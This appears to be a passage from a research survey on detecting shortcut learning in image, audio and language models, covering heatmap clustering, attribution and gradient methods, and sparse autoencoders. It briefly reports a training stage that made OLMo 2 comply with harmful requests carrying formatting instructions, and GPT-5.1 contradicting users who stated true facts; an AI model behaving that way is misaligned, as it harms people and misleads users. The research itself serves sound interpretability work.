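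Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier identified nearly every spurious model even from heatmaps of images that lacked the signal and came from an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. Relying on the signal had apparently also changed how the models processed images without the signal.

This result is compatible with the earlier study, because explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to see. But the result doesn't give the engineer a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier needed 140 models labeled by whether they relied on the signal, and anyone who could supply those labels would already know what the signal was. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on a square and then apply it to models that rely on a stripe. Success would suggest that shortcuts leave some general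 trace in explanations.

### Looking for ten exceptions

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* put clustering itself to a difficult test. Several methods for repairing a model require labels showing which images contain the confound. The researchers tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy and compared them with the true ones.

Four of the five datasets had 1,000 images in two classes of 500, and each came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the confound matched the class in 98% of cases. For example, 490 of the 500 smiling faces had a bold watermark and 490 of the 500 other faces had a faint one, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and the other had ten exceptions. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance.

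The last column of the table concerns the groups of exceptions. It gives the share of images in each of SpRAy's groups that had the right label:

| Dataset | What the model should use | Confound | Correct labels among the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82% to 100% |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a face is smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 20% and 58%; asymmetric version failed |
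| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | Both versions failed |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 73% and 82%; one class failed |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around the follicle | Size of the follicle | 63% and 76% |

The 20% comes from the ten faces that were not smiling but had a bold watermark. SpRAy's group contained 30 images, only six of which belonged there.

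Most of these models had certainly learned the shortcuts. On new images, accuracy in the worst-affected group was 1.8% for the symmetric squares, 7.3% for the smiling faces and 9.2% for the tissue images. It was 38.2% for blond hair, so that model probably relied less on gender. This may partly explain why its heatmaps didn't separate by gender.

The researchers suggest several other reasons for the failures. Gender shows in many details, such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin, so it has no single place in a heatmap. The watermark was in every picture and varied only in how bold it was. Ten exceptions may also be too different from one another to form a recognisable group. Clustering did not seem to depend much on whether individual heatmaps were easy to read, since some clear heatmaps of faces clustered badly, while rougher heatmaps of squares clustered well. It probably depends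 on whether heatmaps within a group resemble one another and differ from the rest.

Even the successes took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps, after trying different layers and settings. They knew which confound to look for, and doubted that a practitioner without this knowledge could get the same results.

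Two of the failures would have interested an engineer looking for unknown shortcuts. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped a few pictures that had a black bar across part of the image, which appeared in only one class. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. Nobody had planted either cue, and both got in the way of the labels the researchers wanted. The researchers did not investigate these cues further, so it is unclear how much either one affected the models' answers.

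### Cues that form no group of their own

A heatmap shows which pixels are relevant, which is not very informative when a cue covers the whole image. For example, a purple tint covers the same cells a pathologist would examine, so a heatmap that highlights those cells is consistent with both the shortcut and the proper method. Clustering relevance inside the network reduces this problem. Background brightness covers nearly all of a Squares image, yet SpRAy labelled it better than any other confound. The clearest groups came from a middle layer, where separate parts of the network can respond to the background and to the small square.

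If a cue appears in every example of a class, like the tag on the hand X-rays, clustering has no unaffected heatmaps to separate from the affected ones. Comparing classes may help. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried this with sound recordings in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter.

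Their program silences or masks short pieces of a clip to find which moments most affect the classifier's answer, and keeps roughly the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe the moments it keeps. A text model then reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and lists sounds that recur in one class but not in the others. A sound stays on the list if at least three of the six audio models support it.

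Four of the five classifiers had learned the planted shortcut, judging by a significant drop in performance when the accompanying sound was absent. The lists revealed three of the four shortcuts: laughter for the applause classifier, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. The shortcut for birds was wind, but the list contained only "continuous sound", which might still have led a careful listener to it.

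Bolaños and colleagues point out that these sounds did not appear on the lists for classifiers trained on clean clips. That is weak evidence, because the clean clips were chosen to exclude them. The fifth classifier is a better control, because its dog recordings contained clocks but it had not learned to rely on them. No clock appeared on its list. This is only one case, though, and the lists also contained errors, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs.

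Rare cues are also easy to miss because they affect so few heatmaps. If a watermark appears in 1% of a class of 1,000 photographs, it affects ten heatmaps, and an analyst could easily mistake these for stray points or never open that group. The black bar in the tissue images stood out even though few pictures had it, but it was vivid and looked much the same each time. The ten faces with the wrong watermark differed in nearly everything else, and SpRAy grouped most of them with other faces.

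## Can language-model behaviours be grouped by their causes?

SpRAy can compare heatmaps because they all share the same grid. Texts don't share one, since the tenth word of one question has no particular relation to the tenth word of another. Heatmaps over words could therefore look completely different even if the model relied on the same cue in both texts.

A language model's output is also harder to analyse than an image classifier's. A classifier gives one score for "horse", whereas a language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own attribution. The model could usually have given many other acceptable answers. An analyst who explains only one of them may learn why the model chose its wording but not why it gave that answer.

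To work around the missing grid, researchers have tried comparing different answers to the same prompt, or comparing texts through the model's weights, which are the same for every text.

### Many answers to one prompt

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) groups a model's possible answers to a single prompt. The method samples 500 different answers of up to 20 tokens and gives more weight to the more probable ones. A separate model turns each answer into a *meaning vector*, so that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors.

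The program then computes an *attribution signature* for each answer, which lists how much each internal feature of the prompt supported it. The features come from *transcoders*, networks that imitate part of each layer with only a few features active at a time. If feature *j* has activation *h*ⱼ and the answer has *T* tokens, the signature's entry for *j* is

*a*[*j*] = (1 / *T*) Σₜ *h*ⱼ · ∂ℓₜ/∂*h*ⱼ

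Here ℓₜ is the model's score for token *t* minus the average score of all the tokens it could have written. If a feature has an activation of 2 and ℓₜ rises half as fast as the activation, the attribution is 1. Each *j* is one feature in one layer at one position in the prompt. All 500 answers follow the same prompt, so the entries in their signatures correspond and the program can compare them directly.

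Finally, the program looks for the grouping that minimises

*L* = *H* + β[γ*D*ₘ + (1 − γ)*D*ₐ]

*D*ₘ and *D*ₐ measure how far the answers lie from the centre of their group, in meaning and in attribution. *H* is the entropy of the grouping, −Σ *P*ₖ log *P*ₖ, where *P*ₖ is group *k*'s share of the total weight. It is 0 for a single group and grows as the answers spread over more groups. An objective of this form is called a *rate-distortion* objective, a term from data compression. The rate, *H*, is the information needed to say which group each answer belongs to, and the distortion is the detail lost by replacing each answer with its group's centre. Raising β produces more groups, and γ sets the relative weight of meaning and attribution.

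Suppose all 500 answers say nearly the same thing, but half of them depend on different features from the other half. Splitting them into two equal groups raises *H* by 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the split lowers *D*ₘ by 0.02 and *D*ₐ by 3, then with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 their weighted sum falls by 0.01 + 1.5 = 1.51. This is more than 0.69, so the program makes the split. Clustering on meaning alone (γ = 1) would lower the sum by only 0.02, so the program would keep the answers in one group.

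When prompted with "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", Qwen3-8B made up many different artists. With a low β, the program found three groups of answers, each containing a variety of artists. The answers in each group shared a style: a solo artist with the song title in bold, a band with a description of its members, or a plain title. With higher values of β, these groups divided into five and then nine.

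This makes sense because the model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so the feature activations *h*ⱼ are the same for all 500 answers. The signatures can differ only in how strongly those features support each answer's tokens, and formatting changes the tokens. The result is interesting, but a preference for bold type is not a shortcut.

### Do the groups reflect causes?

Cho and colleagues ran the method on 300 ambiguous questions and compared it with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied to meaning alone or attribution alone. Their method had the lowest combined distortion in 94% of settings. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, its distortion was 4.66, compared with 21.10 for K-means on meaning and 14.83 for K-means on attribution.

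This comparison favours the method, because the method directly minimises the distortion being measured, while standard K-means minimises a different distance. The two kinds of distortion are also on very different scales. In that example *D*ₘ was 0.18 and *D*ₐ was 9.15, so meaning contributed only about 2% of the supposedly balanced score. On another model, Gemma3-4B, K-means on attribution alone did better in several settings.

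Steering is a better test. For each group, the researchers took the most central answer, picked the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions in its signature, and turned them up or down while the model processed the prompt. If these features cause the group's answers, turning them up should raise the scores of those answers and turning them down should lower them. The table gives the range of rank correlations between steering strength and the change in score. A correlation of 1 would mean the score always rose as steering strength increased. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

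| Model and questions | Central answer of a joint group | Random answer of the same group | Central answer of a meaning-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ambiguous questions | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, ambiguous questions (5 features) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.83 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

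In three of the four tests, steering worked for the joint groups but not for groups based on meaning. This is decent evidence that the signatures pick out features with some causal influence. However, the central answer clearly beat a random answer from its group only in the first test. In the last test, completely switching off the features raised the scores of the group's answers, which is the opposite of what the method predicts.

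The bigger limitation for finding shortcuts is that somebody has to choose the prompt. A shortcut usually matters because it affects many inputs, but signatures from different prompts cannot be compared directly. Signatures may also become less informative for long answers, because they cover only the prompt's direct influence. In Qwen3-4B, the model's own earlier words had more influence than the prompt by about the thirtieth token.

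### Comparing texts through the model's weights

Gradients make it possible to compare different prompts. The gradient used here lists how the model's error on a text would change with each of the model's weights, so it has one entry per weight, whatever the length of the text. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for two texts, their gradients should point in similar directions.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) used this idea to look for separate skills in a small language model with 19 million weights, not counting its word embeddings. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with more than 90% confidence. They computed a gradient for each prediction and grouped the predictions by the angles between their gradients, using spectral clustering, the technique SpRAy uses for heatmaps. Many of the 400 groups made sense. Most contained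 predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason, but one contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

This method assigns every prediction to one group, as if it had one cause. The researchers thought this assumption was probably unrealistic, and it is a particular problem for shortcuts. The aeroplane classifier described earlier relied mostly on the aeroplane and a little on the border, so a method that allows one cause per answer would probably put its answers in the "aeroplane" group.

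Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, allow several causes per answer. For each text *x*, they average over the answers *y* that the model might give, weighted by their probability:

*F*(*x*) = E[∇log *p*(*y*|*x*) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*)ᵀ]

This matrix describes how sensitive the whole range of answers is to each combination of weights, so it also reflects influences on answers to which the model gave a lower probability. The program then approximates each matrix as a sum of shared components, *F*(*xᵢ*) ≈ Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ*h*ⱼᵀ, where *W*ᵢⱼ is non-negative and measures how much component *j* matters for text *i*.

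Matena and Raffel tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. To see whether a component could capture one influence among several, they looked for components whose top 16 texts all had the same correct label even though the model's predictions for them varied. On film reviews, 15% of their components did, compared with none of the groups from gradient clustering and about 1% of the features from a sparse autoencoder. However, this measure counts only components that match the correct label. They acknowledge that it could miss a flawed rule of thumb that really influences the model, and shortcuts are often flawed rules of thumb.

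Their causal test doesn't have this problem. They shifted the model's weights along a component's direction and compared the effect on its top texts with the effect on random texts. For film reviews, the predictions changed 16.5 times as much on the top texts as on random texts, compared with 3.8 times for gradient clustering.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) also separated influences, in this case on how a model's error on each token fell during training. Grouping the whole error curves recovered only a fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens. Splitting the curves into components before grouping them revealed other skills as well.

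### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applies the idea to training documents to find out what they teach a model. It works without a behaviour chosen in advance, whereas earlier methods for tracing behaviour to training data start from one and score every document against it.

The model was Gemma-3 4B, which Rosser trained further on 5,000 instructions with responses, adjusting only 2.2 million added weights. The method has five steps:

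1. For each document, compute the gradient of the model's error. This is the change in the weights that the document would encourage.
2. Keep 50 directions for each of the 136 blocks of weights, and divide the gradient along each direction by the square root of its curvature. A direction with a curvature of 100 shrinks tenfold, while one with a curvature of 1 stays the same. Without this step, a few very sensitive directions would dominate the result. It leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
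3. Learn a dictionary of 500 components, or *atoms*, and rewrite each gradient *g*ᵢ as a sum of a few of them: *g*ᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*d*ⱼ, where most of the coefficients αᵢⱼ are 0. Sparse autoencoders do something similar with activations.
4. Give each atom a *coherence* score, which is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 documents. A score of 1 means they all point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated on average.
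5. Convert an atom back into a change to the model's weights, so that adding or subtracting it can steer the model.

Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and Rosser describes most of the atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent were short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction (0.672), yes/no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting things into categories (0.614).

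Rosser then steered the model with five atoms, trying five strengths in both directions. For each atom there were 100 test prompts, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and a simple text-matching program checked whether it occurred. The table shows the highest and lowest rates:

| Behaviour | Coherence | Without steering | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
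| Writing code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that this atom captured something real, since randomly damaging a model is unlikely to make it write more bulleted lists. The falls to 0% are less convincing because random damage could easily stop a model from answering "yes" or "no", and Rosser reports that the model became incoherent when steered strongly with the yes/no atom. The only baseline was the unsteered model, so we can't tell how much effect a random change of the same size would have had.

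The atom for bulleted lists had the largest effect but ranked only 41st for coherence, so an analyst who inspected only the top-ranked atoms would have missed it. Atoms for rare or varied behaviours might rank even lower.

### Has any of this surfaced a surprise?

Neither Cho and colleagues nor Rosser reports finding an unanticipated shortcut, and neither planted a shortcut to test whether their method would find it. Gradient Atoms recovered arithmetic, grammar correction and classification, which is reassuring but unsurprising because the training data included these tasks. The "refusal" that Rosser also lists among the discoveries means replies such as "Please provide the input" when an instruction is incomplete, so it is less relevant to safety than it sounds.

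Even a very coherent atom may not reveal a shortcut. Suppose most yes/no questions containing "always" had the answer "no", and the model learned to rely on that word. The documents might still produce a coherent atom for yes/no questions, because Rosser's atoms mostly reflect the kind of response required. To find the shortcut, someone would have to notice the pattern in the questions and then test the model with the word removed.

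*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closer to a real discovery. It studied OLMo 2 7B before and after a training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This stage had accidentally made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

The researchers looked for such changes without naming them in advance. For each ordinary user prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the old model's answer from those for the new model's answer. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in the training data, then clustered prompts and training pairs by the similarity of these differences. Some clusters showed changes in formatting or longer greetings, but two contained harmful requests that the old model refused and the new model answered.

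Nobody had planted this problem, but the researchers already knew about it in a more specific form. The clusters mixed requests with and without a formatting instruction, and the researchers do not claim that clustering alone would have identified the instruction's role. In one of the two clusters, the training pairs favoured refusal, so a pair's similarity to a behaviour didn't mean that the pair had taught it.

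Removing suspected training data and retraining the model is a more direct test of cause. Goodfire removed 30,000 of about 378,000 training pairs, which cut the harmful responses by 63%. However, it chose those pairs using examples of behaviour it already knew about. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for broad behaviours, several methods of choosing the data, including variants of Goodfire's, often did worse than removing documents at random.

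*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives a clearer example of an unintended cue. It reports that GPT-5.1 sometimes contradicted a user who had stated a true fact. The model was reacting to some feature of the prompt, regardless of whether it knew the statement was true. The researchers built one tool to find such failures and another to trace them, once found, to particular chunks of training data.

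## How do sparse autoencoders list features that nobody named?

Grouping texts by their gradients can show that a model processes them alike, but someone still has to work out what the texts have in common. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) provides something closer to a list of properties. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of features and rewrites each activation of a larger model as a sum of a few of these features. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares them to tags on a text. Nobody chooses the tags in advance, so one of them could be a shortcut nobody had thought of.

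### Writing an activation as a short sum

If *x* is an activation, the SAE approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is on this input, and *b* is a fixed offset. Nearly all the *f*ᵢ are 0. For example, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a classifier of news articles whose activations have 768 numbers. The paper's dictionary has 6,144 features, but only 8 can be active on any one token.

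The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes the *f*ᵢ from *x*. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions to get the approximation *x̂*. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². Some designs keep only the *k* largest *f*ᵢ and set the rest to 0. Others add a penalty for activity, so the quantity to minimise is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

Suppose *x* is (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use the first two with strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone with strength 5. Both options rebuild *x* exactly, but training favours using the third direction alone because that takes one feature instead of two and has a total strength of 5 instead of 7.

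Peng and colleagues explain why such features might match human concepts. A large dataset covers many concepts, but a single text usually contains only a few, so a short sum describes it naturally. The model's own neurons are harder to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Still, training rewards only sums that are short and accurate, so a feature doesn't have to mean something to a person.

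### Putting a feature into words

Dictionaries can contain millions of features, so researchers usually get a language model to label them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) gives a language model ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and asks what distinguishes them. The researchers collect three candidate labels this way. A second language model then decides which of 200 further texts fit each label, and the researchers keep the label that best separates strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones.

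Labelling can introduce errors even if the feature itself is good. *DECODE* (2026) warns that the labelling models tend to give unfaithful explanations. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) finds that ready-made labels are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training data. He therefore writes new labels from the texts under study.

A label can also be accurate but too vague to help. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one description may fit many features. If a dozen features are all labeled "sports news", one might actually respond to a particular agency's byline, and an analyst who read only the labels would miss this.

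Movva and colleagues derive a limit on how much damage a poor label can do. Let *S* be the difference in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, ignoring its sign, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

|*S*(label) − *S*(feature)| ≤ (1 − *m*) / *q*

*m* is either the share of feature-activating texts that fit the label or the share of label-fitting texts that activate the feature, whichever is smaller. *q* is the smaller of the share of all texts that don't fit the label and the share of all texts that don't activate the feature. It is close to 1 for rare properties.

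Suppose a feature is associated with a difference of 0.30 in how often people click on a headline. If *m* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95, the label's difference must be within about 0.11 of the feature's, so the label must also predict clicks fairly well. If *m* is only 0.6, the two differences can be up to 0.42 apart, so the label might not predict clicks at all.

### From a dictionary to a list of suspects

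To search for a shortcut, an analyst computes the features of every text in a dataset, ranks them by their association with some outcome, and labels the top ones. Ranking features by how well they predict the correct label reveals properties of the data, including confounds that the model may not use. Ranking them by how well they predict the model's answers gives candidates for what the model relies on, though most of these may be legitimate. The model's errors can be an especially informative outcome, because a shortcut causes mistakes when the cue appears without the class or the class without the cue.

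Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that can rank features in all these ways. It could, for instance, find the features whose texts the news classifier most often labels "Business" when they are actually "Sci/Tech". A feature that activates on only two texts, both misclassified this way, would score 100%, so the analyst also has to check how common the feature is, which the tool shows.

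Five PhD students each explored the news classifier with SAEfarer for half an hour. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the features. Some found features with high error rates where the classifier's confusion looked reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong label. The study was about usability, so it didn't measure how often such a search would find a real shortcut.

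Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, report a more suggestive finding in Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects in pictures. One feature responded to hands, and it was often active when the model reported a knife or a mobile phone, even in some pictures where the object was absent or unclear. Nobody had planted this cue. The researchers found it by looking at the pictures that activated the feature most. They did not remove the hands to see whether the model stopped reporting knives and phones, so the feature might accompany the mistakes without causing them.

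*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes three claims about a feature, each of which needs its own test. The feature may predict a property, it may steer the model when someone turns it up, or it may be part of how the model normally reaches its decision.

### A hundred false finds

Searching a large dictionary for features associated with an outcome produces false positives. If none of 10,000 features is related to the outcome, and the analyst keeps every feature whose association would arise by chance only 1% of the time, about 100 will still pass. A language model will label all of them, and some of the labels will sound plausible.

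False associations still turn up when some of the associations are real. In Carlson's example, 100 of about 10,000 features really matter, and the significance threshold is the usual 5%. Even if all 100 pass, about 495 of the others also pass by chance, so 83% of the 595 findings are false. With a 1% threshold, about half of the findings would be false.

One solution is a stricter threshold. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 1% becomes one in a million for 10,000 features. The chance of even one false find is then at most 1%, but the test is also likely to miss weak associations, and an accidental shortcut may well be weak. Carlson's method instead limits the chance of making *k* or more false finds, where the researcher chooses *k*. It also estimates from the data how the tests depend on one another, because related features tend to pass or fail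 together. The 100 false finds in the first example could therefore be 20 in one dataset and 300 in another.

The other solution is to test the candidates again on data that wasn't used to choose them. If 100 irrelevant features passed the first test at the 1% significance level, only about one should pass the second at the same level.

Movva and colleagues combine the two approaches. They select 20 features with a regression that penalises non-zero coefficients, label those features, and have a language model mark which held-out texts fit each label. They then test the labels, not the original features, with a threshold of 5% divided by 20. This has the advantage of testing the claim that a person will read.

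The penalised regression could miss a shortcut, though, because it may keep only one of two features that carry nearly the same information. If a hospital tag appears on almost every pneumonia scan, the regression might keep the feature for pneumonia and drop the one for the tag. An analyst who already knows about one cue can adjust for it and look for what remains. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds such an adjustment into the selection step.

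Held-out data protects only against chance. A confound should also pass the held-out test if those texts come from the same source, so the analyst still needs a counterfactual test to learn whether the model uses the confound.

### Are SAEs better at unknown concepts?

SAEs have done poorly in several large comparisons. Peng and colleagues describe one with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using an SAE. Prompting also beat SAEs at making a model's answers include a given concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority.

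Peng and colleagues argue that these results are weak evidence about discovery, because every task started with a named concept. An SAE is at a disadvantage on such tasks, since its approximation contains no information that was not already in the activation. But researchers have to think of basketball players before they can train a classifier for them. They could find the same concept in an SAE's dictionary without thinking of it first, because the dictionary gives them a broad list of candidates that is short enough to search.

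They also argue that discovery can work even when some features are bad. Once a feature has suggested a concept, a researcher can ignore the feature and check the concept directly in the texts. If the feature was misleading, the check should reveal it. Someone who relies on the same feature to detect or steer a concept has no such check.

Their best evidence is a paper by Movva and colleagues, the same five researchers. It compares their method with three others on restaurant reviews, speeches in the US Congress and pairs of headlines for the same article. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many held up on new data. The costs are for the speeches only.

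| Method | How it finds hypotheses | Confirmed, out of 60 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Selects and labels predictive features | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | Labels the neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | Groups texts into topics | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | Asks a language model for hypotheses | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

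If all 60 SAE hypotheses had been irrelevant, we would expect fewer than one to pass, so 45 is a strong result. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked beat the alternative 16 percentage points more often than headlines that did not, while headlines that asked the reader a direct question won 12 points less often than those that did not. For the speeches, the researchers generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Of these, 28 still helped to predict the party after accounting for 300 phrases that an earlier study had listed as typical of one party or the other.

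This is good evidence that a dictionary can suggest things people had not listed, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. The SAE worked on *embeddings*, a separate model's numerical summaries of the texts, and the outcomes were human clicks, ratings and party membership. The search therefore revealed patterns in the data, not in how a classifier made its decisions. A search of a training set might reveal a confound. Peng and colleagues mention that a similar search of human preference data, which developers use to train chatbots, found that people often preferred toxic responses. A model trained on such data could learn an unwanted preference, but the search alone would not show whether it had.

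Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined a language model that had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. Changing the model's activations confirmed that the feature influenced that line. The dictionary of features showed that the model prepared the rhyme in advance, which would have been difficult to guess from the finished couplet.

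The argument that discovery tolerates bad features has an important gap, because checking candidates can expose false features but can't recover concepts missing from the dictionary.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different dictionary of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained from different starts on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The paper concludes that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of what the model uses.

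Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small and much older language model, and counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

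The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels mentioned word fragments more often (38.9% against 11.3%). Removing unstable features did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

The harm was an average over ordinary text, so it may not reflect a shortcut that matters a great deal for one class but has little effect overall. Shortcuts are often the sort of rare surface detail that unstable features seem to capture.

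Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries lie in much the same region of activation space. Two dictionaries can describe the same region with different features, just as two pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A cue that matches one feature in the first dictionary may be split across two features in the second, with neither ranked high enough for the analyst to notice.

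Searching several dictionaries should help with this. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and kept the most stable ones, which makes the dictionary more reproducible. Someone looking for shortcuts might want to keep the unstable ones too. Searching more dictionaries requires more tests, though, and testing five dictionaries of 10,000 features each at the 1% threshold would produce about 500 false finds.

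### Features that disappear into others

Training the autoencoder to use few features at once can also hide a concept that the model represents clearly, a problem called *feature absorption*. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It activates on 95% of such tokens but misses an arbitrary 5%, because other features activate on them instead.

Absorption tends to happen when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions *p* and *m*, each of length 1, and a text about pigs has the activation *p* + *m*. Separate features for "pig" and "mammal" would need a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (*p* + *m*)/√2 rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1.41. Training favours the single feature because its total strength is lower, and the "mammal"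 feature stops activating on pigs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple setting of this kind.

A confound can create the same relationship by accident. Imagine that every X-ray of a child's hand has a hospital tag, and so do a few X-rays of adults' hands. In this dataset, "child" implies "tag", so the SAE might learn one feature for tagged children's hands and another for tags on adults' hands. An analyst who ranked features by their association with the answer "child" would find the first feature, but its label would probably just be "child's hand". The second feature would look irrelevant because it responds only to adults' X-rays.

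If the tag appeared on all the children's X-rays and nowhere else, the SAE would have no basis for separating the two. Training the dictionary on a wider collection of images, where tags and children often occur apart, should make this less likely. *DECODE* notes that absorbed features look perfectly coherent in isolation, so checking labels one at a time won't catch the problem.

### What may have no feature at all

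Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that embeddings are built from a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two large embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method.

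They also found that absorbed features can come back. The feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. Allowing the smaller dictionaries more active features removed the dip, so some of the absorption others reported may come from allowing too few active features.

Even this theory is not very encouraging about rare cues. Its main result guarantees that a dictionary of size *m* recovers feature *i* if

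*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of texts in which the feature occurs, *C* is a constant, and *T*(*m*) is the average number of features per text that are rarer than the *m* most common ones. If *C* were 1 and *T*(*m*) were 0.05, the guarantee would cover only features that occur in at least 5% of texts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and simulations recovered many more features than it guarantees. But common features are still recovered first, and a watermark on a handful of images is recovered late.

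Other results suggest that SAEs can miss many features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) traces some gaps to the designs themselves, each of which is built on an assumption about how concepts are arranged. A design can miss a concept that doesn't fit its assumption, while another design finds it.

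Korznikov and colleagues also compared SAEs fully trained on a real model with versions whose dictionaries stayed partly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones 0.90. A feature that is easy to label is therefore poor evidence that training has found something the model uses. SAEs could still help with discovery, since even a partly random feature could point to a real pattern that later tests confirm. But an analyst who finds nothing suspicious in a dictionary has learned little about whether the model has a shortcut.

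### Graffiti and bird feeders

Shortcuts are also hard to tell from legitimate cues when features are ranked by their association with a class, because both predict the class. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to separate the two automatically by looking for features that strongly influence the model's prediction of a class but rarely appear with that class in less biased data.

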